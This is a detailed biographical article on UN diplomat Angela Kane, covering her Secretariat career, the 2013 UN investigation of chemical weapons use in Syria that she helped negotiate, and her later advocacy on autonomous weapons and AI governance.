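# Angela Kane: her career at the United Nations and in arms control

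## Education and rise through the UN Secretariat, 1977 to 2012

Angela Kane is a German diplomat who worked in the United Nations Secretariat from 1977 to 2015. She became head of the UN's management department in 2008 and of its disarmament office in 2012. In the disarmament post, she negotiated access to Syria for chemical weapons inspectors. Since leaving the UN she has worked from Vienna on nuclear and biological risks and on the governance of artificial intelligence.

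The Secretariat is the UN's permanent staff, led by the Secretary-General. It carries out decisions that member states make in bodies such as the General Assembly and the Security Council. An Under-Secretary-General usually heads a department, and an Assistant Secretary-General, one rank below, often runs part of one. When Kane became an Under-Secretary-General, *German Named Top Manager for United Nations* (2008), from the German broadcaster DW, placed the rank second only to the Secretary-General, but the Deputy Secretary-General ranks between the two.

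Officials at this level have less freedom than their titles suggest. Member states must give a department a mandate for its work, and their contributions fund it. The United Nations General Assembly has reaffirmed in a resolution that its Fifth Committee, where every member state has a seat, approves the Secretariat's posts, funds, and personnel and financial policy. An Under-Secretary-General who wants to create a post or move money therefore has to persuade diplomats whose governments pay for it. Kane worked under these conditions for much of her career before 2012.

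### Education and length of service

Born in Hamelin, Lower Saxony, in 1948, Kane attended university in Munich and took her degrees in the United States, at Bryn Mawr College and the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. She then worked for the World Bank in Washington and for private industry in Europe. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Angela Kane of Germany as Assistant Secretary-General for Political Affairs*, a biographical notice from September 2005, describes her studies and early jobs and gives 1977 as the year she joined the UN staff. It is also the fullest official list of her posts up to then.

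Biographies differ widely on how long Kane worked at the UN. *Angela Kane*, a 2012 profile from the body that prepares for the nuclear test-ban treaty (CTBTO), describes a 30-year UN career, while UN News' *New UN advisers on Africa and disarmament affairs announced* (March 2012) gives more than 35 years. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's farewell statement, in UNRCPD's *Statement by the Secretary-General expressing ‘utmost gratitude’* (2015), says she had 35 years of experience before 2008, which would mean she joined in about 1973. DW says she joined in the early 1990s.

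The best-supported date for the start of Kane's UN service is 1977. When the UN sent her to Eritrea in December 2002, its announcement, *Secretary-General Appoints New Deputy Special Representative for Ethiopia and Eritrea* (2002), credited her with 25 years of service, which also implies a 1977 start. She left in 2015, so the 38 years given in the International Bar Association's *Angela Kane, former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs* is about right. The host of the Carnegie Council podcast *Is AI Upending Geopolitics?* (2022) mistakenly introduced her as having been an Under-Secretary-General for 13 years. She held that rank for seven, from 2008 to 2015. The larger number roughly fits if it includes her time as an Assistant Secretary-General, which began in January 2003.

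### First posts and the El Salvador talks

Kane's first political job was as a junior officer in the cabinet of Kurt Waldheim, Secretary-General until 1981. Postings in Jakarta and Bangkok gave her experience of development work. In the late 1980s she handled disarmament issues and the World Disarmament Campaign, the UN's effort to build public support for arms control. She therefore already had experience in the field when she took charge of the UN's disarmament work in 2012. She also monitored elections in Nicaragua and El Salvador.

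In 1990 and 1991 she assisted Álvaro de Soto, the Secretary-General's Personal Representative for the Central American Peace Process, in the negotiations to end El Salvador's civil war. The government was fighting the FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla movement that had launched a large offensive in November 1989. Many people took the offensive as evidence that the army could not win, but others, especially in the Salvadoran military, concluded from its failure to topple the government that the guerrillas could still be beaten. According to the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, de Soto's careful conversations with representatives of both sides in December 1989 and January 1990 led them to agree that it was time for talks.

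The two sides initialled their agreement at midnight on 31 December 1991, the last day in office of Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar. In UN Chronicle (2015), de Soto called the process the first UN mediation of an internal conflict. Kane played a supporting role. She then spent four years as Principal Officer for political affairs in the office of the next Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali.

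### The UN website and its rules

From 1995 to 1999 Kane was a manager in the Department of Public Information, where she ran the UN's publications, their marketing and sales, and its information resources. According to the UN's 2005 notice, she initiated the move into online publishing and developed the home page in all official languages. On the Carnegie Council podcast, she claims a smaller role in the move to online publishing but confirms the notice's account of her work on the home page.

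When Kane arrived, her superior had just launched a website with a couple of pages of basic information in English, and he was proud of it. After about a month she asked when the next pages were coming, and he replied that the job was done. She said the site needed more material, and he asked her to take it over, which she did for two years. A small group worked on it out of the library, coding each page separately. Kane seems to have been the person who made the site grow, though she did not start it, contrary to what the podcast's host had suggested.

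As the site grew, member states became involved and wanted it in languages besides English. Kane proposed starting with French, the Secretariat's other working language, but speakers of the other four official languages, Russian, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, wanted theirs too. Then some of the missions, the offices that states keep at the UN, pointed out that they had no internet access, and the Secretariat drew up a plan to give them computers.

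The harder fight was among the UN's own departments, which competed for the most prominent place on the site. Kane chaired a group that spent two years writing common rules for the UN's presence on the web. The rules were out of date by the time the group finished. She told the story in 2022 to explain her doubts about whether the UN could write rules for artificial intelligence. In her account, the problems were that the technology moved faster than the drafting and that every office had its own interest to protect.

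### Ethiopia and Eritrea

Kane moved to the Department of Political Affairs in 1999 as Director of its Americas and Europe Division, which followed political developments in 89 countries. Secretary-General Kofi Annan then chose her as a Deputy Special Representative for the UN Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea, her first post at Assistant Secretary-General level. The UN announced the appointment on 20 December 2002, effective 15 January 2003, and she took up her duties on 20 January, according to a report by Annan (United Nations, 2003). She worked from Asmara, the Eritrean capital, while a second deputy, Cheikh-Tidiane Gaye, worked from Addis Ababa.

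The two countries had fought a border war for two and a half years. Inter Press Service gives estimates of 100,000 dead and wounded and 600,000 displaced civilians. In the Algiers Agreement of December 2000, both governments agreed to let a boundary commission demarcate the border. The commission ruled in April 2002, and Ethiopia rejected its decision on Badme, a town at the centre of the dispute.

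Demarcation was therefore the mission's main task when Kane arrived, and Annan said this made filling her post particularly important. In February 2003, according to a mission update on ReliefWeb, she was at a sector headquarters in Adigrat, in northern Ethiopia, reviewing logistics for supporting the boundary team with the head of the mission and its force commander. At the time, the mission was also protesting the detention of its locally hired staff over national service. Little came of the planning. Ethiopia did not accept the ruling, and Eritrea later rejected the idea of a UN special envoy because it saw one as a way to bypass the commission. Kane left in spring 2004 with the border still in dispute. According to UN News' *Norwegian national named deputy of UN mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea* (2004), Annan named Sissel Ekaas of Norway to a deputy's post in Asmara only that November.

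### Conference management and the Congo inquiry

The United Nations announced Kane's appointment as Assistant Secretary-General on 4 March 2004, and she started on 1 May (*Secretary-General Appoints Angela Kane of Germany as Assistant Secretary-General for General Assembly*, 2004). She ran the New York headquarters operations of the Department for General Assembly and Conference Management, which arranges the UN's meetings and supplies their interpreters, translators and documents. One of her tasks, called integrated global management, was to run the conference services in New York, Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi more like a single operation.

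Kane's story about translation software probably belongs to these years, though she gives no date. Her side had decided to invest in software to help the translators, who resisted because they feared for their jobs and doubted that any program could match their work. Kane concluded that staff who feel threatened by a tool will not use it well, however helpful their managers think it is. New York then chose one product and Geneva, which has a large translation service, chose another that was not interchangeable with it. Kane and her colleagues could not get agreement on a single standard, and both systems stayed in use.

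Kane had the same difficulty on a larger scale during her three years leading an information technology board for the whole UN system, including agencies outside the Secretariat. The board met twice a year. She hoped its members would train each other and perhaps buy software together at a discount, but each had its own budget and rules. Member states also objected to mixing funds because, as she put it, "it is their money". When one large UN body was hacked, the others learned of it only about a year later. Kane concluded that the board exchanged information but did little jointly.

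In January and February 2005, while she held the conference management job, Kane also led a special team that the peacekeeping department sent to investigate allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse against personnel of the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Jane Holl Lute, an Assistant Secretary-General in the department, had told a UN press briefing in November 2004 that there had been 150 such allegations, some of them of rape and of sex with minors. The mission then had about 11,000 soldiers and police and nearly a thousand international civilians.

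Dahrendorf (2006) gives the best account of the team's work in *Addressing Sexual Exploitation and Abuse in MONUC*, a study of what the UN could learn from the scandal. The team found six separate sets of investigations in progress, run by the mission's conduct officer, its military police, its security section, its administration, the UN's internal oversight office and individual national contingents. Nobody coordinated them, and they sometimes duplicated each other's work. At most one of the investigators specialised in sexual abuse. Kane's team centralised the process and recruited specialists, most of them with police training in sex crimes, through a fast-track procedure that took 48 hours in one case. The Independent reported that she had completed nine investigations and had ten under way.

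On 1 March 2005 the mission set up a dedicated office on the basis of this work, the first of its kind in UN peacekeeping. Together, the team and the office had concluded 111 investigations by early October. The mission sent home 36 soldiers and 10 police officers, dismissed one civilian staff member and three UN volunteers, and brought charges against nine other civilians. Dahrendorf views both the team and the office favourably, but she is partly judging her own work, since she led the team's advance party and then directed the office. The office closed that November, too soon in her opinion, and became a conduct and discipline team, a model the UN also adopted in seven other missions.

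### Political Affairs and the Guatemala commission

In September 2005, Annan announced Kane's appointment as Assistant Secretary-General for Political Affairs. She started in December 2005 according to the UN's notice of her next promotion, *Secretary-General Appoints Angela Kane of Germany USG for Management* (2008), though some biographies, including European Forum Alpbach's *Angela Kane*, say 2006. She oversaw two large regional divisions and the department's work on decolonisation and the question of Palestine, and she supported special political missions in Iraq, Nepal and the Middle East. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile *Ms Angela Kane*, she covered every region except Africa.

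Some biographies also credit her with establishing the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala. The commission was unusual in that its international investigators worked inside a country's own justice system, against clandestine armed groups with links to the state. A first agreement between the UN and Guatemala failed in 2004, when the country's Constitutional Court objected that it gave outsiders powers of prosecution that the constitution reserves for the national prosecutor. Under a second agreement, the commission could investigate and join cases, but Guatemalan prosecutors brought them and Guatemalan courts decided them. The UN and the government signed it in December 2006, the Guatemalan Congress approved it in August 2007, and the commission began work the next month.

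Kane most likely supervised the officials who handled the negotiations over the Guatemala commission, since Guatemala fell within her region and the talks came to a head while she was Assistant Secretary-General. That would be a real contribution, but a smaller one than establishing the commission, which the biographies credit her with. Establishing it took a treaty, a court's consent and a vote in Congress, all beyond an Assistant Secretary-General's power. The UN did not mention Guatemala when it summed up her work in May 2008, when the commission was eight months old.

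### Under-Secretary-General for Management

Ban appointed Kane Under-Secretary-General for Management on 13 May 2008, and she took over from Alicia Bárcena of Mexico on 1 July. Her department handled personnel, finance, procurement and support services, and the renovation of the New York headquarters. The Arms Control Association, on whose board she later sat, calls the department the largest and most complex in the UN.

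According to her biographies, the job involved managing an annual budget of $11 billion and more than 50,000 staff worldwide, plus $2 billion for the renovation. The UN's regular budget for 2010 and 2011 together was a little over $5 billion, so the $11 billion figure makes sense only if it includes peacekeeping, which cost more than the rest of the Secretariat's work. She administered this money, but member states decided what most of it was for.

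The headquarters project was the complex's first full renovation since 1950. The 40-storey tower housed most of the UN's New York staff of about 4,500. DW described Kane as the woman in charge of the project. She inherited the design and the approved cost of about $1.9 billion, both from 2006, and a separate executive director ran the works day to day. Completion was due in 2013, but the project ran late and over budget. The General Assembly building reopened in 2014, two years after Kane left the department.

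The main staff reforms of her tenure also began before her. In his 2008 announcement, Ban credited Bárcena with leading the push for management reform, and the General Assembly had already decided in 2007 to replace the UN's old system for settling disputes with its employees. UN staff generally cannot sue their employer in national courts, so they have only the internal system. On 1 July 2009 two new tribunals with professional judges opened, one for first hearings and one for appeals. Before going to the first tribunal, a staff member normally had to ask for a review of the disputed decision, and Kane's office handled those reviews for the Secretariat. New staff rules came into force on the same day and reduced the many contract types to three. Her department had to prepare both changes within a year of her arrival.

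Kane chaired the steering committee for Umoja, a large information technology project to replace the separate software systems that UN offices used to manage their money, staff and supplies with a single one. The UN planned to have it running throughout the Secretariat by the end of 2012, but the first offices did not start using it until 2013. Kane's earlier effort with translation software had failed because different offices used incompatible systems, but this time the General Assembly had backed a common one.

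Ban announced on 25 January 2012 that Kane would leave the management post as part of changes to his senior team at the start of his second term (IISD, 2012). On 8 March, the United Nations announced her appointment as High Representative for Disarmament Affairs (*Secretary-General Appoints Angela Kane of Germany High Representative for Disarmament Affairs*, 2012).

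## High Representative for Disarmament Affairs and the Syria investigation, 2012 to 2015

Kane's new department was much smaller than the one she left. The High Representative heads the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and advises the Secretary-General on arms control. She can bring governments together, provide staff and papers for their meetings, and urge them publicly or privately to do more, but she cannot make a state give up a weapon or open a site to inspectors. "The only leverage you have is moral suasion," Kane said after leaving the UN, in Starritt's interview *How to disarm a dictator*.

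Kane told governments what she intended to do and asked how they would react, because she had learned that they dislike surprises. States without nuclear weapons mostly supported her. The nuclear powers never told her outright that they would keep their weapons, but they cautioned her not to go too far. She also used the post to raise new subjects, including autonomous weapons.

### The nuclear agenda

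Much of the agenda she inherited came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states forgo nuclear weapons and five nuclear powers commit to pursue disarmament. In May 2010 its members had adopted a 64-point action plan and called for a 2012 conference on ridding the Middle East of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Kane also had to deal with the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the main standing forum for negotiating arms treaties. It works by consensus and had not produced a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

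Little of this progressed while she was in office. The United States announced in November 2012 that the Middle East conference would not take place that year, and the organisers never found terms that both Israel and the Arab states would accept. The Conference on Disarmament remained deadlocked. In May 2015, shortly before Kane left, NPT members failed to agree on a document at their five-yearly review, mainly because they disagreed about what to do about the Middle East conference.

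Kane told Starritt that nuclear disarmament was a stated goal but was not happening. The world's arsenals had shrunk from about 70,000 weapons at the height of the Cold War to 16,000 or 17,000, but the United States had begun a modernisation programme that would run for more than 20 years. She took some hope from the Humanitarian Initiative, a group of states that brought American and British officials to a conference in Vienna, where survivors of nuclear testing in Nevada and Utah spoke. Still, she saw no sign that states would outlaw nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty outlawing them, but none of the nuclear-armed states was among them.

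### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

In Syria, Kane could draw on a more specific power, the Secretary-General's standing authority to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons at a member state's request. The General Assembly granted this authority in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988. The Secretary-General can open an investigation without a vote, so no permanent member of the Council can veto it, but the team needs a government's consent to enter its country. The UN has no inspectors of its own for these investigations and borrows experts and laboratories from other organisations.

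The mechanism mattered because Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the convention, therefore had no right to inspect there on its own authority. CBW Events' chronology *Syria and Chemical Weapons* explains that the convention does allow the OPCW to lend its resources to the Secretary-General when an allegation concerns a state outside the treaty.

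On 19 March 2013, two years into Syria's civil war, the government and the rebels accused each other of a chemical attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. The next day the government asked the UN to investigate, and on 21 March Ban announced that it would. After the announcement, France and Britain asked him by letter to investigate alleged attacks near Damascus and in Homs as well as the one at Khan al-Assal. To lead the mission, Ban appointed Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had been a chief inspector for the UN in Iraq. Kane assembled the team and arranged its support.

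### The dispute over sites

Kane sent the Syrian government proposed terms on 28 March. An advance party flew to Cyprus on 7 April, expecting to go on to Syria soon, but waited there until 12 May because the UN and Syria disagreed over which sites the team could visit. Syria wanted it to visit only Khan al-Assal. In letters that spring, Ban and Kane replied that the Secretary-General had to consider every credible allegation from any member state, according to the investigation's final report, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013).

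Sellström had some sympathy for the Syrian position. He told Lund (2014), in *Searching for the Smoking Gun*, that a sovereign state had rejected the idea that unfriendly governments should have a say in what the UN investigated on its territory. In another interview, excerpted by EA WorldView, he summed up the Syrian argument as "We don't want an Iraq in Syria." But an inquiry limited to one incident chosen by a party to the war would have had little claim to impartiality.

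Kane says she broke the deadlock by threatening to close the mission. In her account, she told the Syrians she was going away for a week and would see no point in continuing if nothing had changed by the time she returned. Syria's ambassador then called to say he was about to give a press conference and that his government would invite her to Damascus. UN documents confirm the invitation, but Kane is the only source for the threat.

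Kane and Sellström met Syria's deputy prime minister, foreign minister and deputy foreign minister on 24 and 25 July. By then the UN had 13 reports of chemical attacks, but Damascus had accepted an inquiry into only one, according to The Moscow Times' *UN Chemical Weapons Experts in Syria*. Kane had travelled overland from Beirut and was jet-lagged, and her hosts were fasting for Ramadan. After two days she told them the talks were going nowhere and she would book her flight home. She says they then agreed to two sites besides Khan al-Assal. She did not tell them which two, so that nobody could destroy the evidence.

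The joint statement in UN News' *Talks on chemical weapons probe 'productive'* mentioned only "an agreement on the way forward". An exchange of letters on 13 and 14 August settled the terms. The team would have up to 14 days in Syria, extendable by agreement. It would investigate the Khan al-Assal incident and two from April, at Saraqueb in the north-west and in Sheik Maqsood, a neighbourhood of Aleppo.

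Kane called the agreement "a really great success", but the inspectors never reached any of the three sites. Rebels had captured Khan al-Assal in the week of the July talks, and the team later judged the journey too dangerous. For Saraqueb, the team relied largely on its earlier work in Turkey, where its members had watched the autopsy of a woman who died after the incident. The agreement was still valuable because it brought the inspectors to Damascus on 18 August.

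### Access to Ghouta

Early on 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of suburbs around Damascus that was partly in rebel hands. Sellström saw the pictures on television before breakfast. At a meeting at about ten o'clock, he took the senior Syrian representative aside and asked to see what was happening. The representative answered that the reports were propaganda and that the team could not enter an area where there was fighting. Ban then told Sellström to negotiate access formally, and Sellström got the same reply.

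Ban sent Kane back to Damascus, where she held talks on 24 and 25 August. She needed a pause in the fighting as well as permission to enter, because the inspectors could not work under bombardment and the government did not control the places they had to reach. By her account, the Syrians first offered to stop firing for two hours, then agreed to five after she objected that the journey alone took at least an hour. Sellström recalls that 24 hours of negotiation produced a pause of five hours a day for four days. The United Nations' *Statement Attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* confirmed that Syria had promised to cease hostilities at the sites.

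That covered only one side of the front line, so the night before the first visit, the team negotiated a separate ceasefire with the opposition over Skype. It also asked a prominent local rebel leader to take "custody" of the convoy, and a local doctor to prepare rooms and gather survivors.

Neither Kane nor Sellström explains why the government gave way. Sellström found this second delay "more suggestive" than the first, though he acknowledged that security, sovereignty or a wish to hide conditions in the besieged suburbs might explain it. Talk of American air strikes was growing during the negotiations, and it probably helped Kane.

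On 26 August a sniper fired at the convoy on its way to Moadamiyah, in western Ghouta. Sellström, who was in the second car, thought the gunman had deliberately aimed at the first, which carried the team's main negotiator with the opposition. He believed the gunman wanted to frighten the negotiator rather than kill him. The inspectors continued to Moadamiyah and worked there for two hours. On 28 and 29 August they spent another five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, in eastern Ghouta. Over the four days of ceasefires, they had seven and a half hours at the sites, working in protective suits in temperatures of about 40 degrees Celsius.

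### What the inspectors found

The team had asked doctors in the two areas to present 80 survivors, chosen for severe symptoms or a clear memory of the attack. It examined 36 and took blood from 34. Two laboratories tested the blood independently. One found signs of sarin exposure in 29 samples and the other in 31. Fourteen of the 15 urine samples were positive, and all three hair samples were negative. Because the team had looked for the worst affected, these figures can't be used to estimate how many people the attack harmed, though they do show what had poisoned the survivors.

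The inspectors also took 30 samples from the impact sites and their surroundings, and most contained sarin or chemicals left by its production or breakdown. They measured and photographed the rockets. One type had a warhead that could hold about 56 litres of liquid. People had walked over the sites and moved fragments before the team arrived. To rule out tampering after collection, at least one inspector stayed with the samples, or they were kept under tamper-proof seals, until OPCW laboratory staff took them over at Rotterdam airport on 31 August.

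In the Ghouta report, published on 16 September, the team found "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets containing sarin had struck all three places (United Nations, 2013). The report gave no death toll. Sellström told Lund that he would not be surprised if hundreds had died, but that hospitals as small as those he saw could not have treated as many people as some opposition sources reported. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* gives an estimate of 1,400 dead.

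The inspectors returned to Syria from 25 to 30 September to finish their other inquiries. Member states had by then reported 16 incidents, and the team had enough credible information to investigate seven. It refused to rely on samples whose handling it could not trace, including Russian ones from Khan al-Assal and French ones from Saraqueb that had tested positive for sarin. In its final report in December, the team supported five of the seven allegations, with differing degrees of certainty.

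| Incident in 2013 | Conclusion | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August | Clear and convincing evidence of use on a relatively large scale, also against civilians | Sarin in rockets, surroundings, blood and urine |
| Khan al-Assal, 19 March | Credible information supporting the allegation of use against soldiers and civilians | Pattern of illness typical of nerve agents; no site visit, no trace of an agent in the team's samples |
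| Jobar, 24 August | Evidence consistent with probable small-scale use against soldiers | One of the team's four blood samples positive; mine clearance had spoiled the site |
| Saraqueb, 29 April | Evidence suggesting small-scale use, also against civilians | Signs of sarin in the organs of one dead woman; no proven link to the site |
| Ashrafiah Sahnaya, 25 August | Evidence suggesting small-scale use against soldiers | Five government blood samples positive, with DNA matching the patients; the team's own later samples negative |
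| Bahhariyeh, 22 August | No corroboration | All blood samples negative |
| Sheik Maqsood, 13 April | No corroboration | No further information |

The victims in Jobar and Ashrafiah Sahnaya were government soldiers, and Syria had reported both incidents itself. Soldiers were also among the victims at Khan al-Assal. The government could therefore cite parts of the final report in its own defence, though the United States had blamed it for Khan al-Assal as well.

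### Why the report named no culprit

Ban told the team in its terms of reference to establish the facts about the alleged use of chemical weapons, but did not ask it to say who was responsible. The day after the Ghouta report came out, Steve Inskeep asked Kane, in NPR's *Is It Possible To Remove Chemical Weapons In Syria Under Current Conditions?*, what the point was of an investigation that did not say who did it.

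Kane replied that no team had ever reached the scene of a chemical attack within four or five days and collected so much first-hand evidence. She hoped that such a rapid inquiry would deter anyone thinking of using these weapons. The UN had put the facts before the world, she said, and others could draw their own conclusions. But when Inskeep mentioned analysts who thought the evidence pointed to the government, she doubted that they had looked at the report. This was a weak answer, because the inspectors had recorded the rockets' dimensions and markings and had concluded that those in eastern Ghouta probably came from the north-west. Analysts use such details to work out who fired a weapon.

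The limit had a practical advantage, because the team depended on the Syrian government's consent and a government has less reason to admit inspectors who may accuse it. Sellström also did not think he could have named a culprit if he had been free to. He told Lund that his team had no evidence to say who did what and could not compare the sarin with Syria's official stocks. But he was unimpressed by the government's case against the rebels. When he asked how they could have obtained chemical weapons, officials spoke of smuggling through Turkey and laboratories in Iraq, but denied that anything was missing from their own stores.

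Chemical attacks in Syria continued, which supported the objection more than Kane's hope of deterrence. In August 2015, two months after she left office, the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW body to identify those responsible. Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017, and OPCW members gave their own organisation that task the following year.

### How Syria came to disarm

In the interview, Kane attributes the deal on Syria's chemical weapons to John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, and Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, although Starritt's introduction credits her with negotiating a ban on the weapons with Assad's government. In her account, Kerry remarked that there would be no problem if Syria gave up its chemical weapons, and Lavrov took him up on it. Kerry made the remark in answer to a reporter at a press conference in London on 9 September, not to Lavrov, as Kane believed.

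The timing also suggests that her mission did not lead Syria to disarm. On 14 September, two days before the Ghouta report appeared, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The change since July was the threat of American force. According to the BBC's *How chemical weapons have helped bring Assad close to victory*, Washington backed away from military action when Russia persuaded Assad to give up the arsenal.

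On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to declare all its chemical weapons and destroy them under international supervision. The resolution acknowledged the inspectors' report. UN-supervised tests had confirmed the use of sarin, so Council members no longer had to argue over whether a chemical attack had taken place. The resolution also provided for enforcement measures if Syria did not comply, but imposing them would require another resolution, which Russia could veto.

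### The declared stock and the hidden one

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission, led by Sigrid Kaag of the Netherlands, oversaw their removal between October 2013 and September 2014. About 30 countries helped ship the chemicals abroad for destruction. Lund reported that only 11 per cent had left Syria by March 2014, but the removal was complete by that summer. Removing them during a war was an achievement, and it kept a large quantity of chemicals from both the government and armed groups such as Islamic State.

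But the declaration was incomplete. According to Reuters' *How Syria continued to gas its people as the world looked on* (2017), inspectors found that Syria had not listed sarin. Syria said it had used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of sulphur mustard for research, amounts inspectors thought far too large to be credible. It also said it had converted 2,000 chemical bomb shells to conventional use, but could show no evidence. Meanwhile, helicopters dropped chlorine bombs on opposition areas. In April 2017, a nerve agent attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun killed at least 90 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Death by Chemicals*, which blamed a government warplane.

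In September 2013 Kane told NPR that, from what she had heard, the Syrian government was cooperating well. By 2017 she was telling Reuters, in remarks that OODA Loop reproduced, that "reluctant" was a polite word for its cooperation. She also criticised Ahmet Üzümcü, the head of the OPCW, for not pressing Damascus harder over the gaps and not doing more to support his inspectors. VCDNP (2017), the Vienna centre where she then worked, quoted her as saying that in his place "I would go to Damascus and I would confront these people."

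Üzümcü rejected the criticism, saying that it was not his job to ensure full compliance with the treaty and that the OPCW's mandate was to confirm the use of chemical weapons, not to assign blame. Kane had defended her own mission in much the same way in 2013, but she was now complaining about an incomplete declaration, and checking declarations is part of the OPCW's work. Still, a confrontation probably would not have achieved much. When Kane negotiated in August 2013, Syria faced the prospect of American air strikes. Four years later, Russian forces were fighting on Assad's side, and Russia could veto action against him in the Security Council.

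Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the OPCW, according to UN News (2025). In 2021, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government opened sites and archives to the inspectors. In 2025, Izumi Nakamitsu, Kane's second successor as head of the disarmament office, told the Security Council that more than 100 further locations might have been involved in chemical weapons work (the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*).

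The largest find came in May 2026, when Syrian teams working with the OPCW located more than 70 undeclared rockets and aerial bombs and ingredients for sarin, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. Nakamitsu told the Council in June that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reported. Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame. Even so, the discovery considerably strengthens the case that Assad's forces carried out the attack. In 2014, Sellström had told Lund that the origin of the rockets in eastern Ghouta was unclear.

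The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By September, Syria had also declared another production facility and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, ThePrint reported. In August, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, told its members in November that inspectors had early that month identified what they believe to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

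## Autonomous weapons and AI: her public positions since 2013

Kane's interest in autonomous weapons dates from 2013, the年 of the Syria investigation. That year Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, brought her a copy of his report on "lethal autonomous robotics", his term for weapons that select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. Diplomats now call them lethal autonomous weapons systems and campaigners call them killer robots, but states have never agreed on a legal definition.

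Kane said on the Carnegie Council podcast in 2022 that she had not focused on the subject before, especially as a human rights issue. Campaigners had started earlier. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* argued against autonomous weapons because machines lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and because victims would struggle to hold anyone accountable. At the time, some experts expected the weapons within 20 to 30 years.

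Heyns wanted states to pause development of the weapons and to be open about how they review new arms, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. He presented his report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, in the first debate on the subject in an international forum. UN Geneva (2013) reported that he told the Council the discussion needed people who work on disarmament. This probably explains his visit to Kane.

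Jarmo Sareva, a UN disarmament official, delivered Kane's statement at that debate, according to *Consensus*, a report by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban. The campaign's tribute to Kane, *UN's Angela Kane on killer robots*, wrongly says she spoke there herself. Her first article on the subject, *Killer Robots and the Rule of Law*, followed in July. In it, she compared the law to a tortoise and the arms industry's technology to a hare. She asked for "some global standards" and suggested that the UN's disarmament forums and the General Assembly take up the matter.

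### Finding a forum

Kane then tried to interest governments in the report. She explained on the podcast that ambassadors do not read every UN report, so she had to persuade them that this one concerned something important that was still in development. She had considered taking the subject to the General Assembly, but it seemed too small for that forum at the time.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) looked more suitable. It has separate protocols on particular weapons, "a grab bag" in Kane's words, and states can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them. They did so in 1995 for lasers designed to blind people permanently, banning them before any army had used them in war. Opponents of autonomous weapons wanted a preemptive ban too.

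Brazil and France had also suggested the CCW at the May debate. In November 2013 its members agreed to begin talks, and experts held their first meeting in Geneva in May 2014. Stop Killer Robots credits Kane with "leading efforts" on the issue, which is fair if it means that she used her office to draw attention to it, but governments made the decision to hold talks.

She also gave the campaigners practical help. They met her twice in 2014 about the shortage of women in the talks, and several women were due to speak at the next meeting, in April 2015. About 1,200 scientists and robotics specialists had sent a letter to the ambassador chairing the meetings. When they told Kane, she said he could do little with it, and they then sent it to the Secretary-General.

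The laser precedent was less helpful than it looked, mainly because armies could manage without blinding lasers, while several large militaries want autonomy in their weapons. Autonomy is also a capability rather than a single device with one purpose. Engineers can add it to many kinds of weapon, often by changing the software, and an inspector cannot easily see whether a drone has it.

### From standards to a ban

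On 27 August 2014 Kane went beyond asking for standards and called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, according to UNRCPD's *High Representative Kane in Telegraph (UK) Article Calling for Pre-emptive Ban* (2014). "It becomes a faceless war. I think it should be outlawed," she said in the Telegraph interview, which also appeared in TimesLIVE's *Killer robots ready to suit up*. She asked who would be responsible when such a weapon killed someone. She said many developing countries feared that others would use these weapons on their territory, as they had used drones. She wanted governments to be more open about their programmes but acknowledged that the decision lay with the states able to build the weapons.

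Kane said she personally believed that no weapon should fire without human intervention. Taken literally, that would rule out landmines and the guns on warships that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Few governments would give up those guns, so a ban would need a narrower definition, and the Geneva talks have struggled to find one.

Huw Williams, an editor at IHS Jane's International Defence Review, doubted in the same article that there was much to ban. He knew of no programme to build such weapons. Existing machines could work out the best route between points people had set, but people still decided whether to fire. He added that commanders would lose control of the battlefield if they gave up that decision, and that accountability for mistakes would be a real problem. These concerns suggest that armies have their own reasons for caution. But the war in Ukraine has since given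 them a strong reason to accept the risks, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that can finish an attack alone does not need that link.

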